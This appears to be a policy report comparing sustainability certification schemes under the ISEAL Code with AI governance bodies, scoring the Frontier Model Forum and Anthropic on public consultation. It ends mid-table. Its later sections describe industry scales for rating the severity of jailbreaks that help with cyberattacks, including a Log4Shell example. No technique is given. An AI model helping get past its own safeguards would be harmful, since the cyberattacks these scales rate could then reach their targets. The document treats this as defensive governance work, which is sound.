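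Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012), published that December, said that the accreditation agency had begun an investigation at once and expected a full report in early 2013. Both organisations were also working on improvements to the SA8000 system. The agency did act, but after the deaths, and it was investigating a certification company that it had itself accredited.

The certificate may even have done harm. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *The human Price*, reported that the owners' lawyer cited it as proof of a model business. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that neither the owners nor KiK had a reason to make the factory safer once an auditor had declared it safe. This is hard to prove, since the owners might have done nothing anyway, but a buyer who sees a certificate may well stop asking about safety.

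### The palm oil auditors

In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and its Malaysian partner Grassroots argued that bad audits were a widespread problem in the RSPO's palm oil scheme. Their report, *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, described cases in which auditors had missed or played down breaches of the RSPO's standard. Some concerned poor assessments of which forests were worth protecting, and others concerned the treatment of workers or conflicts over indigenous communities' land. In a few cases the groups accused auditors of colluding with plantation companies to hide violations.

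The RSPO already had an outside accreditation body to check its auditors. But growers chose and paid the auditors, which according to the report was one source of the trouble. In the terms of the present ISEAL Code, the RSPO had an independent overseer (7.19), but it was in doubt whether the overseer used its authority well enough to ensure honest audits (7.20).

The RSPO's members responded in the same month with a resolution on the quality and oversight of assessments, and the RSPO set up a task force to carry it out. In 2019 the two groups published a second report under the same title, which argued that the task force had failed to deliver much of what the resolution promised and that the old weaknesses remained. The RSPO was an ISEAL member in 2017, between the two reports, so membership did not end the criticism.

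These reports show that serious failures happened, but not how common they were, because campaigners picked the cases for having gone wrong. Certification could also do some good on average despite many poor audits, if enough growers change their behaviour in case their auditor is strict.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Researchers can measure how often auditors are wrong only by checking their work on a fair sample of sites. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year by private firms, which reported to the state's regulator. As in most certification schemes, each plant chose and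 paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
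- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had caught at most about 12% of the offenders. Many of the readings they reported were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless readings would have fallen on both sides of it.

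Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly where their pay did not depend on the plant, so lack of skill was not the main problem. Plants audited under the new arrangement cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

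This is the best evidence available on whether audits are accurate, and it matters here because the ISEAL Code does not address who chooses and pays the auditor. In its first assurance code, in 2012, ISEAL acknowledged the "inherent conflict" in an auditor's wish to keep a client, and said in the code's guidance that openness about potential conflicts was the single most effective way to deal with most of them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests otherwise, since everyone there knew that the plants paid the auditors, and this did not make the readings more accurate.

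The same code addressed the risk that clients would switch auditors in search of a favourable result. It required a new auditor to obtain the client's last assessment report, if there was one, so that unresolved problems would not be overlooked. It also required the auditor, not the client, to choose what to sample. The current chapter on assurance contains neither rule.

The experiment's results may not carry over fully to voluntary schemes. It tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonus. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant, whereas a farm that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme or join a rival one. Finally, the engineers were taking numerical measurements of smoke, which are much easier to repeat than an interview with a frightened worker.

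Still, the objection that reform would be impractical has weakened somewhat, because Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its rules in 2015.

### Whether outsiders have reason to trust a scheme

Experts tend to trust the schemes with the best procedures. Van der Ven notes that other sources, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already identified his top five schemes as rigorous. But a good reputation can be misleading. Bartley describes how Yue Yuen, a manufacturer in China, won praise for corporate social responsibility that went "beyond compliance", until its workers discovered that it had not been paying the social insurance contributions required by law.

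The workers are outsiders too, because they did not design the system that was supposed to protect them. *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report by the American non-profit MSI Integrity, focuses mainly on their position. "MSI" stands for multi-stakeholder initiative, a body in which companies, campaign groups and sometimes governments set standards together. MSI Integrity began as a project at Harvard Law School to help such bodies improve. After studying 40 of them over a decade, including the FSC and the RSPO, it concluded that they were not effective tools for holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse.

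MSI Integrity's case is mostly about companies' greater power within the initiatives. Only 13% of the 40 initiatives had affected people, such as workers or local communities, on their governing bodies. Campaign groups often sat there on their behalf, but they had fewer staff and less money than the companies. They also could not threaten to leave as easily as the companies, without which an initiative has nothing to certify. So even in a long, open and well-documented consultation, everyone involved may know which demands would drive the companies away. MSI Integrity also found that the initiatives had weak methods for detecting abuses and seldom gave victims an effective remedy.

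This evidence comes largely from the initiatives' design, published research and MSI Integrity's own experience, and it does not compare the initiatives' clients with similar companies outside them. Finding little proof of a benefit therefore does not show that there was none, and some evaluations of the FSC did find benefits.

Scheme owners can also reply that they never claimed to replace the law. In many places the realistic alternative to a voluntary scheme is no scheme, and a standard that companies refuse to adopt protects nobody. Van der Ven gives them some support, arguing that when a balanced group controls the standard and an outside body handles certification, it becomes nearly impossible to write rules that serve only a narrow interest.

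But that argument assumes that seats bring influence, which MSI Integrity disputes. The disclosure study gives the critics some support, because schemes with campaigners on their main decision-making body were no more open than others. Van der Ven's own results may also support them. Schemes tended to score higher when an environmental group had started them or paid for their launch, which is a much more powerful role than a seat on a committee. The two studies measured different things, so this evidence is only suggestive.

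Consultation is still useful, though it gathers information much more reliably than it redistributes influence. A drafter who has never met a villager may not know that the village's wells are salty, and a consultation can correct that even if it doesn't change the balance of power.

### Which clauses have evidence behind them

The clauses on overseeing auditors (7.18 to 7.20) have the strongest support, provided that the overseer repeats some of the auditors' work, as the engineers in Gujarat did. But the clauses let the scheme owner choose the method, and an overseer who only read files would probably have passed the audits in Gujarat, where the false readings looked plausible on paper. Clause 2.4 also requires someone to watch auditors at work. That can reveal incompetence, but an auditor who skews results to please a client is unlikely to do it in front of an observer.

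Clause 2.5, on threats to impartiality, comes next because the experiment shows that the threat is large. The code omits the rule with the best evidence, which is that clients should not choose and pay their auditors.

The evidence for the duties to publish is weaker than their popularity suggests. ISEAL members disclose more, but none of these studies tested whether disclosure makes audits more accurate. The case for clause 7.23 rests on common sense, and the same reasoning supports publishing the audit findings too.

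The evidence is thinnest for clauses under which an organisation checks itself, such as annual internal audits (7.12) and a second reviewer inside the same company (7.17). Accreditation (7.21) has slightly better support, but it was in place both in Karachi and in the palm oil scheme. There is some evidence that the consultation clauses (6.5 to 6.7) help schemes find out what people think, but very little that they give those people power over the result.

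## Can the code be applied to frontier AI, and how is the score made?

Applying the ISEAL Code to frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) first requires finding something that resembles a scheme. The two candidates are the Frontier Model Forum, which is the industry's joint body, and the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Neither exactly fits the code's idea of a scheme.

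### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its *Membership* page listed all six in 2025, but in November 2026 its homepage showed only the four founders, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta still belong.

The Frontier Model Forum has three mandates, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*: to identify good safety practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as AI that helps with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute.

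Each of the six board members in the annual report works for a different member company, at least four of them in policy or public affairs. In the launch announcement in *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum also promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds, but the annual report does not list one. Members' fees fund the organisation, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Under American tax law it is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. The Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby, though it sends comments to government agencies and testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

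Most of the Frontier Model Forum's public output is guidance. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* list included 18 short "issue briefs" and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and the security of AI agents. The Forum also manages what is left of a $12 million research fund. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

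### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. They became an industry norm at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025.

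The signatories promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Finally, they promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing the risks and in checking that the company keeps to its framework, so a company can keep this promise by explaining that outsiders take no part.

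Frameworks differ in vocabulary but mostly follow the same steps. For biological weapons, a typical one works like this:

1. The developer describes a threshold, for example that a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a known pathogen.
2. It tests each new model for signs that the model is near the threshold.
3. If the model is close or past it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.
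4. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on all the main parts of this process, including one on third-party assessments. Members can choose whether to follow these reports.

### Does either count as a scheme?

The code's scope has three parts. Leaving aside the condition that the standards concern sustainability, which neither candidate satisfies in ISEAL's usual sense, the comparison looks like this:

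| Part of the scope | The Forum | A developer with a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Sets standards or performance levels | Publishes guidance that binds nobody | Yes, for its own models |
| Enables measurement or verification | Does not check members against its guidance | Yes, by testing models against thresholds |
| Allows claims about the results | Has no label or certificate | Yes, when it announces that a model is safe enough to release |

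The Forum therefore falls outside the code's scope. Its membership rules bring it closest, because a company must document its safety record to join and may then cite its membership as a sign of good conduct. But the Forum does not publish a level of performance that members must reach.

The Forum's newest output is a little closer to a standard, although it grades attacks rather than companies. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Forum had proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It resembles the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws, and takes account of what the attacker gains, how widely the trick works and how easy it is to use. Two people could apply the scale to the same jailbreak and compare their answers, which is hard to do with a brief on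 "emerging practices".

A developer fits the scope better. It writes the framework, so it owns the scheme, but unusually it is also the only client and often the assessor. A shrimp farm in the same position would write its own standard, inspect its own ponds and issue its own label.

The ISEAL code allows part of this, since an owner may do its own assessments if somebody else oversees them (7.19, 7.20). But the code assumes throughout that the owner and the client are different organisations. A developer cannot sign an enforceable contract with itself (2.7), set criteria for admitting itself (7.2) or usefully appeal against its own decision (7.8).

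Other clauses still make sense, and some matter more. In an ordinary scheme, a balanced committee stops one group of companies from dominating the others. When the only company bound by the rules also writes them, a committee with outside members might be the only check on the text. Scoring should therefore leave out clauses that need two parties and judge the rest by the outcome ISEAL intends for each.

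### Reasons not to use the ISEAL Code

Speed is the most obvious objection. The Responsible Jewellery Council (RJC), which certifies jewellery companies, began updating its main standard in 2021. The new version took effect in January 2025, and companies could still choose to be audited against the old one for another year. An AI developer on that timetable would have started revising its standard before ChatGPT was released and would still have been phasing in the new version three years later.

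But the jewellers took longer than the code requires, since a revision needs only one round of consultation. A developer would have to stretch the exception for urgent changes (6.12) to cover a model that is suddenly more capable than expected. For a planned revision, though, a month of consultation would cause little delay if the developer started early.

A better objection is that publishing test results can be dangerous. A full account of how a model helped testers grow a virus, for example, could help someone else do it. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed making some results of this kind public, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest private. A developer could still meet the code's minimum on assessment results (7.23) and comments (6.7) without publishing any dangerous test questions. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test was any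 good, and the code has no solution to that.

The AI industry also has very few firms. The RJC had 2,015 members at the end of 2025 and used 15 audit firms during the year. Rules for sampling clients and keeping auditors consistent are worthwhile at that scale, but nearly pointless with six companies. Few outsiders have the skills to test a frontier model, and those who do may depend on the developer for access to it. However, it is affordable to check six companies thoroughly, which it would not be for 2,000 jewellers.

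The most serious difficulty is that the harms in question are rare and potentially catastrophic. Fisheries and farms fail often, so a scheme can learn from its mistakes. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens in five years is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the figure would be about 0.995. Five years without an incident are almost as likely under the dangerous practices as under the safer ones, so a clean record is very weak evidence of which practices the developer follows. Withdrawing a certificate after an incident would not help much either.

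When results are hard to observe, outsiders have little to judge by except procedure, which is what the ISEAL Code covers. But they also cannot easily tell when a good procedure achieves nothing.

### Reasons to use it

The main argument for the code is that frontier AI has the same problem as sustainability. Companies write rules that they are mostly free not to adopt, then ask the public to believe that they follow them. Sustainability schemes have tried this for some 30 years, and their recorded failures include factories and mines that passed an audit shortly before people died in them.

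Graeme Auld, a co-author of the study of what 113 schemes disclose, also co-wrote *Governing AI through ethical standards* (Auld, Casovan, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), which used the history of private rule-making to describe three paths that such standards can take. Companies may write rules to fend off state regulation, private groups may engage with governments and push for the rules they prefer, or they may set a more ambitious example and hope that others follow. The article placed AI mainly on the second path. It also argued that early standards can gain a lasting advantage, while shocks and changing demands encourage new ones.

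If that is right, it matters who had a say in the first safety frameworks, because later laws may copy them. To some extent this has already happened. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, which was previously voluntary, but lets them decide much of the content.

The code also has the practical advantage that ISEAL wrote it for other industries, so nobody can have designed it to make a particular AI company look good or bad. The drawback is that no AI company ever agreed to it, so a low score shows that a body lacks features ISEAL expects of a credible scheme, not that it broke a promise.

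### Twelve criteria

The scoring method uses four criteria for each of three subjects: consultation (C), transparency (T) and verification (V). Each criterion is based on one or more clauses of the code.

| Criterion | Clauses | What an AI body needs for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Public consultation | 6.5 | Two public rounds on a new framework and one on a revision, with enough time to reply |
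| C2 Balanced participation | 6.6 | A process open to anyone, with active efforts to reach affected groups that rarely take part |
| C3 Published comments and responses | 6.7 | The comments, or accurate summaries, and an explanation of how it considered each material issue |
| C4 Balanced decision-making | 6.9, 6.10 | A varied body that decides the content, with no group in control |
| T1 Standards, procedures and change logs | 6.20, 4.4 | Public drafts, final texts and procedures, and a record of what changed |
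| T2 Governance and income | 2.10 | Public information on the owner, scope, governing bodies and sources of income |
| T3 Assessment results | 7.23 | A public list of what it assessed, the method and at least the basic result |
| T4 Complaints and outcomes | 3.5, 3.6 | A complaints route open to everyone, and published summaries of outcomes |
| V1 Auditable requirements and method | 6.16, 7.3 | Requirements that two competent assessors would read the same way, and a defined way to test them |
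| V2 Independent assessment and decision | 7.15–7.17, 7.20 | Controls on assessors' conflicts of interest, and a decision by someone who did not do the assessment |
| V3 Oversight of assessors | 7.18, 7.19 | Regular checks on the assessors by a body independent of them |
| V4 Consequences of non-conformity | 7.6, 7.9 | Set consequences and deadlines for unmet requirements, and a check that the problem is gone |

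The method is stricter than the code in one respect. Clause 4.4 requires an owner to keep change logs but does not require it to publish them. The scores use only public evidence, so an owner gets credit under T1 only for changes that outsiders can see.

The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- **0:** there is no public evidence of the practice.
- **1:** the practice is partial or ad hoc.
- **2:** the practice is established but has a material gap.
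- **3:** the practice meets the clause.

On C1, for example, a developer that never mentions consultation gets 0. One that reports having asked some experts for advice gets 1, and one that regularly invites public comments but allows only a week for them gets 2. A gap is material if the clause requires the missing element and an outsider would want it before trusting the result. A promise earns no points until the developer acts on it.

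A company that scores 0 on a clause may still follow the practice. It may consult widely in private, for example, but outside readers cannot know that, and these clauses are meant to give them a reason for trust.

The maximum is 12 points for each subject and 36 overall. Items are weighted equally for convenience. Evidence from audits in Gujarat suggests that independent checks on auditors (V3) do more good than a list of income sources (T2), but nobody knows how much more. Invented weights would make the total look more exact than it is. The three subtotals are more informative than the total.

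### Legal duties and functions never claimed

Two marks qualify the scores. An **L** means that the law compels the practice, or enough of it to affect the score. This matters for judging how well voluntary governance works. If a developer publishes its framework because California requires it, readers benefit just as much, but the publication is weaker evidence of the company's good intentions.

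An **N** means that the body never claimed to perform the function. The Forum does not claim to certify anyone, so a 0 for its oversight of assessors would be correct but slightly unfair.

The share of available points is

*S* = (sum of the scores) / (3 × number of criteria counted).

Suppose an industry body scores 4 on consultation, 5 on transparency and 0 on verification, with an N on all four verification criteria. Its share is 9/36, or 25%, if every criterion is counted, and 9/24, or 38%, if those four are left out. Criteria marked L can be left out in the same way.

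Both figures are useful because the lower one shows how much of a credible scheme exists, and the higher one shows how well the body does what it set out to do. Quoting only the higher figure would reward modest ambitions, since a body could raise it by disclaiming every function it performs badly.

### A trial run on the jewellery industry

The Responsible Jewellery Council (RJC) is a good test case because, like the Forum, it was started by companies in its own industry. Its 14 founders in 2005 included Cartier, Rio Tinto and Tiffany. It became a full member of ISEAL in 2012, according to its *Code of Practices* (2013). RJC members must be certified against the *Code of Practices*, which covers areas including human rights, the sourcing of materials and waste.

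The RJC holds Code Compliant status, as ISEAL's *Responsible Jewellery Council* confirms, but it earned that status under the three older codes. ISEAL began evaluations against the current code in October 2025. The RJC has until October 2029 to complete an evaluation against the whole code, and can do so in stages.

Most of the evidence for the scores comes from the Responsible Jewellery Council's *2026 Annual Progress Report* (2026).

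| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | Two 60-day rounds on an update, then a further 60-day round for the full revision |
| C2 | 2 | A procedure for seeking out under-represented groups, but no breakdown of who took part |
| C3 | 1 | A general account of how comments fed into the draft, without the comments or the responses |
| C4 | 2 | A balanced committee recommends, but an industry board approves |
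| T1 | 3 | Public standards, procedures and summaries of the main changes |
| T2 | 3 | Public information on legal form, governing bodies and income |
| T3 | 2 | Certificates and audit histories, but gaps on suspended members and audit firms |
| T4 | 2 | Detailed complaints statistics, but restrictions on who can complain and how |
| V1 | 3 | 45 provisions, with rules on audit method, timing and sampling |
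| V2 | 3 (L) | Outside firms carry out the audits and now also decide on certification |
| V3 | 3 (L) | An independent body oversees the audit firms |
| V4 | 3 | Graded breaches with deadlines, verification and sanctions |
| **Total** | **30 of 36** | Consultation 8, transparency 10, verification 12 |

C3 is the least certain of these. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *Code of Practices (COP) review 2024* gives the dates of the first two consultation rounds and explains that their comments would inform the new draft, but it does not include the comments. ISEAL records that an earlier evaluation had led the RJC to work on how it communicates consultation outcomes. A published summary with responses would raise the score to 3.

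On C4, half the members of the Standards Committee come from outside the industry, which is far more balance than on the Forum's board. But the committee only makes recommendations, and it was the RJC's board that approved the newest standard, on laboratory-grown stones, in February 2025. Eight sectors of the jewellery trade elect three directors each, so nearly all the people who make the final decision come from companies that must follow it. Under the articles, no company or sector should predominate, which protects miners from retailers but does little for people who live near a mine.

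T2 earns full marks because the clause only requires a scheme to disclose its dependence on industry, not to reduce it. The information is not entirely reassuring, since commercial members' fees provided 94.5% of the RJC's income in 2025.

The RJC also publishes a good deal about individual companies. The certificate of the manufacturer JAM Jewels, on the website of the Responsible Jewellery Council (2026), gives the audit date, type of audit, materials covered and expiry date. For the Turkish refiner Isgold, the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Summary of Findings* also briefly describes what the auditors did and found. T3 loses a point for two reasons. First, when auditors report a critical breach, the RJC suspends the member's profile from its website during the review, so a buyer may find no information when a warning would be more useful. Second, the RJC publishes results for audit firms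 only as totals, although clause 7.23 also calls for basic information on the assessment of assurance providers.

The Responsible Jewellery Council (RJC) reports its complaints figures more openly than most. It received 47 complaints in 2025, accepted 31, settled 28 of those through dialogue and left three for future audits. It attributes much of a rise in complaints about its own conduct to a difficult change of systems. But a complainant who is not a member or auditor needs a "material interest" in the certification, must act within a year, and can stay anonymous only in a whistleblowing case. RJC staff also sit on the panels that investigate complaints, including those about the RJC.

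V2 and V3 carry an L because the law forced the RJC to reorganise. An EU regulation from 2008, which Britain also adopted, lets only national accreditation bodies accredit audit firms. To comply, the RJC had to follow the international standard for certification companies, and from July 2025 it handed its certification decisions to the audit firms. Excluding these two criteria lowers its score only from 83% to 80% (24 of 30 points), so the law has little effect on the percentage.

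The RJC's full marks for V3 deserve some suspicion. The outside overseer, Assurance Services International, assessed 67% of the audit firms in 2025 and recorded 41 non-conformities. In one case it revisited a certified member after an incident, retraced the audit firm's steps and found what the RJC calls "a number of deficits and deviations". The RJC received 959 audit reports that year, and one repeat visit, prompted by an incident, cannot show how many of the others were wrong. The RJC still meets clause 7.18, because the clause does not require repeat visits.

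V4 has a similar weakness. The RJC's rules give a company three months to correct a critical breach, and the company can eventually lose its membership. Auditors found 13 such cases in 2025. In May 2023, however, a fire killed 27 workers at the Peruvian gold mine of Minera Yanaquihua, a certified member that an auditor had reviewed in a limited way two months earlier. The RJC waited for the authorities' official reports, which it had received by January 2024, before suspending the company, so the company remained a certified member in good standing for about eight months after the fire. The score stays at 3 because the clauses cover problems found in an assessment and set no deadline for reacting to a disaster. A scorer who counted speed could reasonably give a 2.

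### What a high score can miss

The Responsible Jewellery Council (RJC) has 83% of the points but still has well-informed critics. In Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Jewellery Council Re. Strengthening Transparency* (2026), nine campaign groups urged the RJC to make its members disclose their suppliers in "red flag locations", places where gold or other minerals carry a high risk of links to conflict or abuse. The London Bullion Market Association, which sets rules for gold refiners, had recently introduced such a requirement for gold.

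The Responsible Jewellery Council (RJC) could ignore the letter without losing a point, because none of the twelve criteria covers this omission. T3 covers what the public can learn about an audit, while the campaigners want the standard itself to require companies to reveal where their gold comes from. Their concern is reasonable, since the RJC itself reports that critical breaches in 2025 continued to involve human rights checks and sourcing from conflict-affected areas.

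The dispute over Alrosa exposed a different weakness. Alrosa, a huge diamond miner partly owned by the Russian state, had served as vice-chair of the RJC's board. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the RJC took legal advice but did not promptly suspend the company. The RJC's executive director resigned in March. The jeweller Pandora left in protest, followed by the luxury groups Kering and Richemont, and Alrosa then suspended its own membership.

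V4 would not have detected the problem, because no auditor had found a non-conformity. The relevant clause, 2.6, on the risks of associating with business partners, is not among the twelve. C4 works better, because the RJC loses marks under it for having a board, like the Forum's, on which companies take decisions about their peers.

The departures damaged the RJC's reputation, but its membership grew from 1,529 in 2021 to 1,675 in 2022. A few large buyers could embarrass the RJC because shoppers know their names and other jewellers want their business. It is harder to see who could do the same to the Forum. Losing one of its six members would be a crisis, but it has no outside customers as members who could leave.

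These cases suggest that a low score is a fairly reliable sign of a missing safeguard, but that a high score does not show whether the standard is demanding enough or whether the organisation will act when an important member is in trouble.

### How other AI scorecards differ

Several groups already grade AI companies, mostly on the substance that the ISEAL Code leaves alone.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, with each criterion graded from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. The last overlaps with the transparency and verification criteria used here. The paper doesn't grade any frameworks, but it suggests applying the rubric through surveys, structured rounds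 of expert judgement or audits.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill, such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One common fault was the lack of any numerical limit on acceptable risk. An ISEAL-based score would miss that fault if the framework's qualitative thresholds were clear enough to test.

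The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, is broader. The December 2025 edition compared eight companies on 35 indicators, and a panel of experts graded them on the evidence. Its six domains include the harms models already cause and whether a company has a plausible plan for controlling AI far more capable than today's. An expert panel can judge things a checklist cannot, such as whether a plan is good, but another panel might well grade the same evidence differently.

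None of the three has a separate heading for public consultation. They cover whether a framework is good and whether the company keeps to it, but much less about who helped to write it, what objections those people raised and what became of the objections. The twelve criteria give a third of their points to that subject, but they don't test whether a threshold is in the right place. A developer could hold an exemplary consultation, publish every comment, hire independent assessors and still set its limit for help with biological weapons far too high, which Stelling and colleagues would be much more likely to notice.

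## Whom do the Forum and the developers consult?

The Frontier Model Forum takes advice from some outside experts. In November 2026 it invited public comments on one of its documents, but only after releasing it. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, apparently without inviting public comment on any of the drafts. The Forum and Anthropic each get 2 of the 12 points for consultation, while the Responsible Jewellery Council got 8.

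OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no scores here because the search for public evidence about their revisions has not yet been done. Their scores cannot be inferred from Anthropic's.

| Criterion | The Forum | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Public consultation | 1: about six weeks of public comment on one document, after its release | 0: no sign of a public round on a draft of its framework |
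| C2 Balanced participation | 1: outside biosafety experts in working groups, but no visible effort to reach affected groups | 0: no sign of an effort to hear from affected groups |
| C3 Published comments and responses | 0: no published comments or responses | 1: a short account of two points that readers raised after a release |
| C4 Balanced decision-making | 0: a board made up of member companies' representatives | 1: the company's board decides, after consulting a trust with no financial stake |
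| **Total** | **2 of 12** | **2 of 12** |

One of the Forum's mandates is to identify best practices, so it claims the function of deciding what counts as good practice. Its zeros are therefore not marked N.

### How the Forum writes its guidance

The Forum's work on biology is the best documented. The Forum says a working group of internal and external biosafety experts met regularly and helped inform three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. The first brief sets out categories of tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the second proposes who should see the results, and the third describes a threshold for further testing or stronger safeguards.

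Outside experts are useful because a software company may not know which step in growing a virus is hardest. But in its account, the Forum does not name the experts or explain who chose them, so readers cannot tell how many were independent of the companies. There is also no sign that the Forum opened any of the three drafts to public comment.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's documents hardly need a consultation. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members use or are researching, along with their known limitations, and the members are the right people to ask about that. The brief on biosafety thresholds is different because it presents an emerging industry consensus on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. Companies can report which thresholds they use, but whether those thresholds are right also depends on how much risk other people are willing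 to bear.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that finding acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". The nearest example of this in its annual report is a side event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where ten panellists discussed how to develop and implement safety frameworks. A panel can air objections, but it does not give the public a draft to respond to or a record of how the objections were handled.

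The Frontier Model Forum has taken part in other bodies' consultations more than it has held its own. It lists five comments that it sent to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and none that it received. One of the five was on a draft testing standard from NIST, the US standards agency, which took comments from the companies when the standard was only an outline.

The Frontier Model Forum still says its board is made up of members' representatives but does not name them, so the individuals may have changed since the December 2025 annual report. That report listed six people, and the three from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had the same jobs at those companies in November 2026. Replacing board members would not affect the score for C4 as long as every seat belongs to a member company.

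At its launch, the Forum promised an advisory board, which could have brought in other views, but the Forum's description of its governance still does not include one. Even with a good advisory board, the companies would make the final decision, but outsiders would have an identifiable person to write to.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The Forum's newest output is also its most open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 of its severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and invites comments by email until 21 December 2026. Ferreira reported the release on 10 November, which gives people about 41 days to comment, compared with the 60 days that ISEAL's guidance suggests for a first round.

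The scale probably did not start with the Forum. In early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, Anthropic published a draft scale of its own. The two use nearly the same four measures:

| Anthropic's draft, July | The Forum's version 1.0, November |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
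| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

The Forum's announcement did not credit the earlier draft, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic had already received feedback from industry partners and the government, and it invited anyone to send criticism by email. It set no deadline and did not promise to publish the comments. Outsiders had about four months to influence what looks like the starting point of the Forum's scale, but they would have had to guess that one company's draft would become the basis for an industry document.

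Outsiders might want to dispute a scale like this. One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Under Anthropic's draft, a zero on that measure ends the scoring.

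That is sensible if the aim is to measure what the model adds to an attacker's existing tools. But a hospital that still runs unpatched software might object that a chatbot can help someone who would never have used a scanner. The hospital could be wrong about how much difference this makes, but it sees the problem differently from a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, and an open consultation is an easy way to learn its view.

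The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Clause 6.8 of the ISEAL Code requires a similar test of whether assessors can use a standard, but it must take place before the standard is adopted. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate relevant input in an updated version. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any. If it does, its score for C3 will rise.

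The Forum can fairly defend publishing first. It describes version 1.0 as preliminary, nobody has to use it, and the companies needed a common way to compare jailbreaks while attackers were already looking for them. A usable scale may also attract better comments than an abstract proposal. But companies may build their procedures around version 1.0 and become reluctant to change it, which would fit Auld and colleagues' argument that early standards can gain a lasting advantage.

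The announcement quotes officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The Amazon official mentions contributing to the scale, so Amazon is still involved in the Forum's work. It is unclear whether Meta is.

### How Anthropic changes its framework

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

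The trust is the reason Anthropic gets a point for C4 and the Forum does not. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, so the board can overrule it. Unlike a villager on a shrimp committee, who represents the village, the trustees also do not represent the groups that a dangerous model might harm.

Anthropic's changelog shows what changed. The last column of the table is a judgement of how each revision affected Anthropic's obligations.

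| Version | Effective | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
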